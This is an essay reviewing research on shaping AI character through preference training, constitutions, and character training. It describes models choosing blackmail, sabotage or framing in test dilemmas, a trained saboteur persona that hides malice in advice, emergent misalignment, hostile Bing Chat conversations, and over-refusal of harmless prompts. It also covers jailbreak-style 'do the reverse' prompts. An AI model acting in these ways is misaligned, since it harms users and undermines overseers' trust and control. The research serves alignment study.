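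Razin and colleagues use the similarity of the model's activations on the two answers to predict which pairs will cause this. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar activations raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised them less.

The two halves of a pair should match closely, but this result suggests that they should also differ clearly in the target trait. The risky pairs in this experiment were those whose answers barely differed in that trait, such as two refusals. The number of differing words did not predict displacement, so shared wording isn't necessarily a problem. For flattery, a risky pair would be a gushing reply as the rejected answer and a slightly less gushing one as the preferred answer.

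### Pairs from opposite prompts

One way to get answers that differ clearly in the target trait is to ask for both versions. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a base model continue the same conversation twice, using prompts that differed only in a note before the assistant's turn. The note described the coming reply as, for example, harmless in one prompt and harmful in the other. They labelled the answer to the harmless prompt as chosen, without checking it. They then fitted a reward model to these pairs and used it to train LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning.

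They compared this with the usual way of getting pairs from an AI, in which the model answers one prompt twice and a model then judges which answer is better. Here, the judge followed instructions like those in a constitution. Human raters compared the trained models on a scale from 1 to 8. The two scores in each row add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie.

| Model that wrote the pairs | Task | RLCD | AI-labelled pairs |
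|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Harmlessness | 5.62 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA-7B | Helpfulness | 5.88 | 3.12 |
| LLaMA-7B | Story outlines | 5.97 | 3.03 |
| LLaMA-30B | Harmlessness | 4.71 | 4.29 |
| LLaMA-30B | Helpfulness | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA-30B | Story outlines | 4.76 | 4.24 |

RLCD's large advantage at 7B nearly disappears at 30B, probably because the 7B model was a poor judge. On harmlessness, the reward model trained on its judgements agreed with human raters on only 35.6% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. RLCD's reward model agreed on 52.4%, barely better than guessing. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the RLCD answers but let the model judge which was better. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the original RLCD on harmlessness in 86.0% of comparisons. With the 30B model, that fell to 54.6%, and the version with judged labels did better on helpfulness and story outlines.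 Today's judge models are far stronger than LLaMA-30B, so RLCD is better evidence that opposite prompts help when labels are unreliable than that they help in general.

The study also compared RLCD with fine-tuning the model only on answers to the positive prompt, which gives a rough idea of what the rejected answers added. With data from the 7B model, human raters saw practically no difference in harmlessness (4.51 for RLCD against 4.49), but they rated RLCD much more helpful on the helpfulness prompts (5.73 against 3.27). The two methods also differ in how they train the model, so the gap can't be attributed to the rejected answers alone.

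A later method, DLMA, checks the pairs instead of trusting the prompts. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, start from the same observation that a model asked for a harmful answer may still write a harmless one. They score each pair by how much more likely each answer is under the positive prompt $p_{+}$ than under the negative prompt $p_{-}$:

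$$R=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid p_{+},x)}{\pi(y_w\mid p_{-},x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid p_{+},x)}{\pi(y_l\mid p_{-},x)}$$

If the first logarithm is 4 and the second is −1, then $R=5$, and the pair shows a clear contrast. If both answers are harmless, the two logarithms will probably be similar and $R$ close to zero. DLMA also replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning with DPO. It subtracts a multiple of $R$ (within limits) from the margin, so the chosen answer needs a larger lead in clearer pairs.

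On one set of safety prompts, using Llama 2 7B and with GPT-4 as the judge, DLMA beat RLCD in 43% of comparisons and lost in 25%. Most of DLMA's benefit still seems to come from the opposite prompts. The full method won 53% to 24% against a version that wrote both answers from the same prompt, but only 30% to 17% against a version without the score.

DLMA's example of a negative prompt tells the model that it can produce any content regardless of ethical considerations, which removes a restraint without asking for harm. Liu and colleagues point out that the rejected answer need not be dangerous, only less safe than the chosen one. A developer can therefore get a usable contrast without generating a fully harmful character.

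### What the rejected answer contributes

Three studies seem to disagree about how much the rejected answer matters. For *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) had a reward model rank five answers to each prompt from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings of those answers. The table gives results for UltraFeedback, the larger of their two data sets. AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of answers to open-ended requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

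| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen answer from low to best quality raised the score by 10.7 points, whereas changing the rejected answer never moved it by more than 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. In another test, they used the model's own current answers as the rejected ones, so nobody had to supply bad examples. This scored 37.6, close to the 35.8 from fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone.

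The TruthfulQA results fit this conclusion less well. Replacing the worst rejected answers with merely low-quality ones lowered the score by 3.6 points, while replacing the best chosen answers with high-quality ones lowered it by only 0.9. The smaller data set doesn't show this pattern, so it may be due to chance. But truthfulness is the closest of the paper's measures to a character trait, so a finding about general quality may not hold for traits.

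Geng and colleagues found that a model can learn from a pair even if it could already write a better answer than either one in the pair. They took a standard preference data set and removed all the answers written by models as good as Llama 3. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, because it imitated weaker models. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised the original model's score slightly, to 64.5. In a larger experiment, they paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, whose developers had used much stronger models to write and judge the answers.

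The two findings are compatible if a model can learn both by imitating the chosen answer and from how it differs from the rejected one. Imitation helps only when the chosen answer is better than what the model would write, and then the quality of that answer matters a great deal. This was probably the case in Pan and colleagues' experiments, where even the weakest pairing doubled the AlpacaEval score. Otherwise, the model can learn only from the difference between the two answers. Geng and colleagues found that once the chosen answers were not much worse than the model's own, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers became the main influence on the result.

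A formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain why making the rejected answer even worse often adds little. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10. If an answer is half as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, its probability is multiplied by about 1/1,000 before rescaling. If it is a tenth as common, the factor is one ten-billionth. Both factors are close to zero in practice, so a more extreme contrast barely changes the result. Swapping the labels inverts the ratio, which again gives the opposite preference.

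The formula treats each answer separately, but a real model doesn't learn that way. Pan and colleagues also derive that training doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. Yet training on pairs of answers with two and three headings led a model to write 81 headings, and training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". A model uses the same parameters for all answers, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of other answers. This lets DPO improve a model beyond its examples, but it also makes displacement possible.

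The third study, *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025), finds that the rejected answer can dominate the update. In the story example, honest criticism starts at a probability of 10%, so its log-ratio can't exceed 2.3, the value it would reach at 100%. The log-ratio of flattery has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by making flattery less likely, whatever happens to honest criticism. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell, and the rejected ones fell faster.

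Their solution, bounded DPO, replaces the current probability of the rejected answer with a mixture of its current and original probabilities. With an equal mixture, this value cannot fall below half the original probability, which limits what the model can gain by making the rejected answer less likely. In the story example, the loss would be 0.57 for outcome A and 0.71 for outcome B, so outcome B would now be worse than no training. On an instruction-following test, the method raised the score from 25.25 to 27.15 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 72.73 to 74.28 for one with 7 billion. These gains are modest, and each comes from a single training run.

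The rejected answer can therefore account for much of the change in probabilities but have little effect on the final model's quality. Ordinary DPO also improved the small Qwen model's instruction following, from 23.03 after fine-tuning to 25.25. Razin and colleagues likewise suspect that displacement is often harmless when the aim is general helpfulness. The risk is greater when dangerous answers lie near the chosen ones, as they did for refusals.

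None of the three studies tested whether a prompt, a steering vector or further fine-tuning could bring the rejected behaviour back after training. They show how preference training changes a model's default behaviour, but not whether it makes the rejected persona easier or harder to elicit.

### The 2019 sign error

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows what can happen when the preference is reversed during a full training run. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Human raters picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and GPT-2 learned to maximise

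$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ is the original language model. The second term is the KL penalty.

A change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that kind of text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same work, calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

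The text stayed fluent because the bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well. Flipping the whole of $R$ would give $-r+\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, which rewards the model for moving away from natural language, and the usual result is incoherent text. The account by Ziegler and colleagues makes sense if the second flip cancelled the first for the penalty alone, so that the model maximised

$$-r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

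The optimal model is then proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets training with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. On this view, the bug reversed the evidence but did not change the prior.

As a made-up example, suppose $\beta=0.3$ and the original model writes a cheerful continuation 90% of the time, an explicit one 0.1% of the time and a particular piece of gibberish once in a trillion times. The cheerful text has a reward of 1, and the other two have a reward of −3. Multiplying each probability by $e^{-r/\beta}$ gives about 0.03 for the cheerful text, 22 for the explicit text and 0.00000002 for the gibberish. After rescaling, well over 99% of the probability goes to the explicit text. The gibberish has the same reward as the explicit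 text, but it stays rare because the original model was so unlikely to write it.

The accident shows that a reward model trained to recognise good text can also guide a model to fluent bad text, and that the data determine what counts as the opposite. The task was to write in a positive tone, but the reversed model wrote explicit stories rather than gloomy ones because the raters had marked explicit stories lowest.

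The accident is much weaker evidence about personas. No comparison run used raters who had never heard of explicit text, so the accident isn't evidence that specifying the unwanted behaviour made it easier to produce. GPT-2 could presumably write such text already, and it produced nothing else only after a training run with the wrong objective. Always producing one kind of content, whatever the prompt, is also closer to a fixation than to a character that behaves consistently across different situations. The researchers also didn't test whether a correctly trained model would be easier to push in the same direction.

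## Constitutions, critiques and principles stated as prohibitions

Preference training requires judgements about which of two answers is better. People can make them, but training takes tens of thousands, and the labels don't show what the raters wanted. A constitution, a written list of principles, lets a language model make many of these judgements instead. Early principles mostly named faults to avoid, so the model had to recognise each fault, and in some methods a model first had to write an answer that contained it.

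### Draft, critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with a model they had trained only to be helpful, which made it willing to help with bad requests too.

1. The helpful-only model answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour. When a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app (which doesn't exist).
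2. The researchers ask the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful. It writes a critique, which says that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against hacking.
4. After four rounds of critique and revision, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts followed by the revised answers.

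They used about 183,000 such prompts and picked one of 16 principles at random for each round. Fifteen of the 16 tell the model to look for a fault, such as sexism, illegal advice or content unsuitable for children. The other asks whether the answer resembles what a sensitive friend or therapist might say.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives them as options A and B, with a question based on a principle, such as which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. A reward model is trained on these labels and on human labels for helpfulness, and then guides reinforcement learning.

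The harmful answer has a different role at each step.

| Step | Role of the harmful answer | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The helpful-only model writes it | No training |
| Critique and revision | The same model reads it, describes the fault and replaces it | No training |
| Fine-tuning | It is absent, apart from any harm that the revisions missed | Makes the revised answers more likely |
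| AI comparisons | The feedback model compares it with a better answer | Teaches the reward model to score it lower |
| Reinforcement learning | The new model may still write one | Makes low-scoring answers less likely |

No step deliberately trains the final assistant to produce a harmful answer. The helpful-only model became more harmful during training, but the assistant doesn't inherit its parameters, because Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a separate pretrained model on the revisions. The reward model does have to represent harm well, and OpenAI's 2019 sign error suggests how the same reward model could be used to train a model toward harm. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their methods also make it easier to train pernicious systems.

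Writing a critique before the revision improved harmlessness scores in small models but made a barely noticeable difference in large ones. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Even without a critique, the model still had a description of the fault, because the request for a revision also lists what to remove.

Human raters found the final model less harmful than an older Anthropic model trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because these raters were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal when both were equally harmless, while the older model had learned from raters who rewarded evasion.

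Training a model to avoid harmful answers also doesn't specify how it should answer instead. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became overly harsh with people who asked bad questions, or added stock phrases telling them that they were valued and cared for. They rewrote some principles to prohibit preachy or accusatory answers as well, which seemed to help.

### Using the draft and its revision as a pair

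Constitutional AI discards the draft once it has a revision. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, kept both and trained with DPO, using the revision as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one. This removes the need for a judge to rank answers.

The researchers wanted a chatbot to avoid a topic that its system prompt forbids and discuss an alternative, such as Nike instead of Adidas. They had a 70-billion-parameter model plan a conversation in which the chatbot ends up mentioning the forbidden topic, write the conversation, then critique and revise the chatbot's last reply. The model tended to leave the topic in if the plan was still in the prompt during revision, so they deleted the plan first. They discarded any pair in which the draft avoided the topic or the revision still mentioned it.

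These pairs meet both requirements for a good contrast. The two conversations are identical until the last reply, and the filter ensures that the last replies differ in the target behaviour. In the pairs that made Llama refuse less often, both replies were refusals.

The table shows how often each model mentioned the topic in test conversations that tended to lead toward it.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
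|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction had no useful effect on the OpenHermes models. After training, it roughly halved the number of mentions, while the rate without an instruction stayed the same. So the models had learned to follow the prohibition and had not become less likely to mention such topics in general. The test used different topics from the training data, though, so it can't show whether training made the models more or less likely to mention the topics in the rejected drafts. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

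The unwanted replies also came from a different model than the one trained on them. As in Constitutional AI, a developer can generate bad examples with one model and train another, but here the second model is trained directly on the bad text to make it less likely.

### Characters written in the first person

A constitution can also describe a whole character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and misaligned ones. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes a willingness to tease the user gently, as long as the teasing stays respectful. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on each persona.

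In the first of two training stages, a stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. These answers are the chosen responses. The model in training answers the same prompts with no instructions, and its answers are the rejected responses. DPO then moves the model from its default persona toward the new one. The researchers added a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen responses. In earlier work on DPO, the same kind of term prevented the fall in refusals.

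In the second stage, the model produces its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, for example by writing a letter to an earlier version of itself or an encyclopedia entry about its character. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tune it on these 12,000 texts, without the constitution in the prompt. They think the texts fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

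The pairs in the first stage are less closely matched than those of Castricato and colleagues, because the chosen and rejected answers come from different models and so differ in whatever distinguishes GLM from Llama as well as in character. The pairs also contain no deliberate examples of the opposite persona. The loving model, for example, learned from loving answers paired with ordinary ones rather than cruel ones.

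The models still became less likely to choose opposing traits. To measure this, Maiya and colleagues gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model then decided which trait the reply showed. The researchers used 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits to calculate Elo scores, in which a trait's score rises when the model picks it over another. Both the loving persona and the "flourishing" persona, which puts humanity's wellbeing first, lowered the scores of traits such as arrogance. The misaligned persona became more argumentative and less remorseful.

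Elo scores are relative, so some traits have to fall if others rise, but the traits that fell most were natural opposites of the ones in the constitution. The three models' preferences also became more similar. The average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. However, GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on models in this way may introduce bias and circularity.

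This is good evidence that developers can reduce an unwanted trait without writing examples of it. It is weaker evidence about whether the trait can still be elicited, because the test measures only which trait a model picks when it has a choice.

### How firmly the new character holds

Maiya and colleagues tested whether a prompt could bring back the default persona. They added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts, then used a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas each reply expressed. When the persona came only from a system prompt, these instructions often overrode it. Personas produced by steering persisted well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most reliable method on average, and its second stage improved on the first.

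The second stage made a larger difference when the trained model had to continue a conversation that began with a reply from the original model. The classifier's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often those it flags are correct, rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

This robustness is welcome in a loving assistant, but the same deliberate training can also make a misaligned persona hard to remove by prompting. One of the added instructions was to reply as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and a misaligned model that stays in character does not follow it.

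The trained characters were also more coherent than the alternatives. A judge compared pairs of replies, and the researchers kept only the verdicts that didn't change when they swapped the order of the replies. The table shows how often the judge found the character-trained reply more coherent.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
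| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| The first stage alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The advantage over prompting nearly disappears in Gemma, whose responses to the character prompts were less theatrical than the other two models', according to Maiya and colleagues. Poor settings may also have hurt steering's results, because the researchers chose its strength by hand and needed values ranging from 0.7 for Llama to 525 for Gemma.

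### The misaligned persona

The misaligned constitution describes a saboteur who hides malice in apparently helpful advice. Maiya and colleagues trained a Llama model on this constitution. When a user says she is fed up with her husband, the model sympathises, suggests that people often stay married out of habit, and asks whether there is "any real justification for continuing this arrangement". They compare this with a reply from a study of emergent misalignment, in which GPT-4o suggested hiring a hitman, and find their model's reply more realistic than the cartoonish villains in earlier work.

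The comparison is anecdotal, as they acknowledge, and the constitution explains much of the difference. It specified hidden malice, whereas GPT-4o had no instructions about what kind of villain to be. The example shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can play a subtle bad character after training on a detailed description of one, but not that a model would develop such a character from training to avoid it.

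This persona also lowered scores on several benchmarks, including ARC Challenge, which consists of school science questions, and WinoGrande, which tests common sense about who or what a sentence refers to.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 45.9 → 34.1 | 54.7 → 35.6 | 43.9 → 35.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 59.2 → 41.9 | 59.0 → 52.7 | 59.0 → 49.3 |
| MMLU | 67.4 → 53.9 | 74.1 → 73.5 | 60.6 → 56.8 |
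| WinoGrande | 72.6 → 68.8 | 59.5 → 67.2 | 61.2 → 61.8 |

Maiya and colleagues suggest that the losses may be intentional, since the constitution encourages plausible but misleading answers and many of the training examples contained subtle errors. Scores on tests of factual knowledge fell more than scores on WinoGrande, which fits this explanation fairly well. But we can't tell from a multiple-choice score whether a model picked a wrong answer in character or no longer knows the right one. Misalignment also doesn't explain all of Qwen's losses, because its flourishing and loving versions lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA too. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that character training has little or no effect on ability.

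### Rejecting bad traits or affirming good ones

A developer who wants a considerate model could train it to agree with "I love to help others" or to disagree with "I insult people". *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its method, Latent Personality Alignment, uses 66 short statements from public personality questionnaires. None of the statements mentions a harmful request.

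The training is adversarial. For each undesirable statement $x$, the method first looks for a small change $\delta$ to the model's activations that makes the model agree:

$$\delta^*=\underset{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;\log p_\theta(\text{agree}\mid x,\delta)$$

It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise $\log p_\theta(\text{disagree}\mid x,\delta^*)$. The limit $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change. In effect, the first step searches for an internal state in which the model endorses the bad trait, and the second trains the model to reject the trait even in that state. The unwanted persona is active during training, but the model is never rewarded for expressing it.

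After 30 steps, Qwen3-8B complied with almost none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, whether they were direct or used one of five jailbreak techniques. The method was less effective on Mistral 7B, where compliance with direct requests fell from 79% to 33% after eight steps. Standard latent adversarial training, which Merzouk and colleagues used for comparison, needs 4,947 harmful prompts.

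The choice of statements affected how much ability the model kept. Merzouk and colleagues trained several versions of the model until each complied with at most 5% of direct harmful requests, then compared them on a shortened MMLU. The version that only rejected undesirable traits scored at least 19% higher than every other version, including those that affirmed desirable traits or did both.

They think this happens because rejecting a bad trait suppresses one narrow direction in the activations, while affirming a good trait constrains many directions, some of which other tasks require. They stress that this is an untested interpretation.

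Another possibility is that "I do not agree with this statement" resembles a refusal, so the training may partly make the model more likely to refuse. On a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the trained model refused 66%, compared with 53% for the base model and 99% for standard latent adversarial training. General refusal therefore can't explain the whole effect, but refusing 13 more of every 100 harmless prompts is a real drawback. It would be useful to add a control trained only to disagree with desirable statements. If it worked as well, the benefit would come from disagreeing rather than from rejecting bad traits.

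One of the controls they did run reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with "I insult people" and disagree with "I love to help others". This version also eventually complied with few harmful requests, but it lost much of its general ability. A badly damaged model can't give much useful help with a crime, so low compliance alone isn't evidence of a better character.

### Positively and negatively worded principles

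*Constitutional AI* didn't compare ways of wording its principles. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 185 principles from earlier constitutions, public surveys and psychology, and labelled each as positive (what a response should contain) or negative (what it should avoid). Llama 3 8B then used each principle to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations, and the researchers checked whether its choices matched the human preference data.

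Positive principles matched human choices better than negative ones did, with an odds ratio of 1.27. The paper describes this as 27% more likely, but the 27% increase is in the odds, not the probability. For example, if negative principles matched human choices 55% of the time, positive ones would match them about 61% of the time.

The result was different when Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on the principles from Anthropic's constitution and had a judge compare its answers with the original model's. The judge preferred the trained model 63% of the time on a principle against aggression, but only 25% of the time on a positive principle about putting humanity first. The ten principles with the best results were mostly negative, and the ten with the worst were mostly positive. However, the lowest score, 23%, was for a negative principle about ethical sensitivity.

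Neither result isolates the effect of wording, because the study compared different principles instead of writing each one in both positive and negative form. The negative principles also tended to be more concrete. "No financial advice" was among the worst at predicting human choices, probably because it doesn't apply to conversations about other topics, such as football. The same narrowness makes such a rule easier to learn. The training conversations also came from a data set about avoiding harm, which would favour prohibitions regardless of wording. Averaged over all the principles, the judge preferred the trained model only 45.5% of the time, so even the better scores come from a model that had mostly not improved by this measure.

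Together with the experiment by Merzouk and colleagues, this suggests that models with about 8 billion parameters learn specific prohibitions more easily than broad ideals. It is unclear whether the word "not" contributes to this effect. To find out, researchers would have to train one model to avoid flattery and another to give candid criticism, using equally specific principles and the same prompts.

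### Reasons and worked examples

Anthropic has since moved from short rules toward explanations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude and, according to the company, explains the reasons behind those values.

Some evidence suggests that reasons help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option after training on different data.

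| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of data, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger version of that data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the second row shows an AI declining an option much like the ones in the test, yet training on them barely helped. Results were much better when the answers were generated with instructions about honesty, transparency and similar values, and those instructions were removed before training. These answers were more likely to discuss why the unethical option was wrong.

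In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, yet this data worked as well with far less text. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated test of misaligned behaviour. This matters because training on dilemmas like those in the test can stop the misbehaviour there without stopping it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

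Most of the effect comes from a step derived from the 2022 revision step. Claude reads each advice conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training. The training data contains only the rewritten answers, so the model improves without learning from rejected drafts. The model still considers the bad option. In one printed example, it lists blackmail first among its options, explains what is wrong with it, and chooses to comply with its shutdown.

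Kutasov and colleagues also mention an experiment in which they trained a model on well-behaved answers that followed a system prompt telling it to stop at nothing. That instruction normally makes misbehaviour more common, but including it in training reduced misbehaviour by more than training on the same answers without it. They give no figure, but the result suggests that developers can make a ruthless persona harder to elicit by including the request for it in training without the ruthless reply.

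Fine-tuning on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs also lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used different documents and a different model, reports that training on documents about aligned AIs and training on documents about misaligned AIs led to similar scores on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

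The new character may also depend on a name. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the dilemmas when the story called the AI something other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and Claude Opus 4.5 still did. Kutasov and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the model is still not fully attached to the Claude persona.

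## The argument that specifying a trait makes its opposite easier to reach

To make a model kind, developers have to specify kindness, and a model that represents kindness well may also represent cruelty well. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) claims that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, it is easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Waluigi is the malicious counterpart of the hero Luigi. Nardo calls the intended character a luigi and its opposite a waluigi, which may behave just like the luigi for a while.

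The Waluigi effect is the claim that specifying a trait makes its opposite easier to elicit than it was before. A user talking a kind chatbot into cruelty supports this only if the same model was harder to talk into cruelty before it was trained to be kind.

### Why expect a hidden opposite?

A prompt doesn't settle which character is speaking. On Nardo's account, the model's output is a mixture of what every character consistent with the text so far might say next, weighted by how plausible each one is. In the post's example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Bob may mean it, or he may be a croissant lover who lives under a breakfast tyranny and lies to survive. Nardo gives three reasons why the second Bob gets a substantial share of the mixture:

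1. Rules imply rule-breakers. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had members who discussed them.
2. An opposite is cheap to specify. Once a description has fixed a character's traits, reversing them takes little extra information.
3. Stories are full of opposites. Heroes have villains, and apparent friends often turn out to be enemies.

Nardo regards these as three versions of one explanation, but they have different weaknesses. A ban on pink elephants makes someone on the forum more likely to mention them, but not the moderator who posted the ban. A chat model is also trained on many conversations in which the assistant obeys its instructions, and these may outweigh what it learned from forums.

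The point about stories has a similar gap. Nardo's example is Cruella de Vil, who reverses nearly every trait of the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians*. But she is a separate character, and the couple stay kind throughout. Only stories with a hidden villain give reason to think that the assistant itself might be one, and their influence depends on how much a conversation resembles fiction. Nardo also argues that a prompt giving a character an IQ of 9,000 looks like bad fiction, in which supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes. Extravagant praise of an assistant's virtue could backfire in the same way.

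### What one extra bit buys

Suppose that a character consists of ten traits, each either present or absent. There are 1,024 possible characters, so picking one takes ten yes-or-no answers, or ten bits. Once the kind character is in place, "the reverse of all of these" takes only about one more bit, for keep or reverse. Nardo expresses this with Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something:

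$$K(\text{waluigi}\mid\text{luigi})\ll K(\text{waluigi})$$

Once developers have done the hard work of specifying the luigi, a user can describe the waluigi much more briefly, as the luigi's opposite.

However, a base model already represents politeness and rudeness before alignment training, and a user can ask it for a rude character in one word. Training the model to be polite can't shorten that description much. The reduction should be larger for an unusual combination of traits.

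People also rarely fear a total reversal of an assistant's traits. The reverse of a polite, honest, intelligent and fluent assistant is rude, dishonest, stupid and incoherent. A dangerous character would keep the intelligence and fluency and reverse perhaps three traits out of ten. There are 120 ways to choose three traits from ten, so specifying which ones to reverse takes about seven bits, compared with one bit for reversing them all.

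The larger problem is that an outcome with a short description can still be improbable. In an efficient code, an outcome with probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits, so two options take one bit each only if they are equally likely. If only one in 1,000 characters introduced as kind turns out to be cruel, "reversed" takes about ten bits and "as described" takes almost none.

Nardo partly anticipates this and suggests replacing $K$ with "semiotic complexity", which is $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the model's own probability. But a waluigi with low semiotic complexity is then probable by definition, so the argument assumes what it was supposed to establish. Preference training also raises the semiotic complexity of cruel answers by making them less likely.

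The short description may still help an attacker, because "do the reverse" is one of the first things anyone would try, though the model may not comply.

### Whether a conversation can turn back

Nardo also conjectures that waluigis are attractors, states that a conversation falls into and doesn't leave. Because a luigi is never rude but a waluigi can pretend to be polite, a single rude reply rules out the luigi, and no number of polite replies rules out the waluigi. As evidence, Nardo cites Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, which became hostile in some widely shared conversations in early 2023. Nardo had seen no example of it becoming friendly again.

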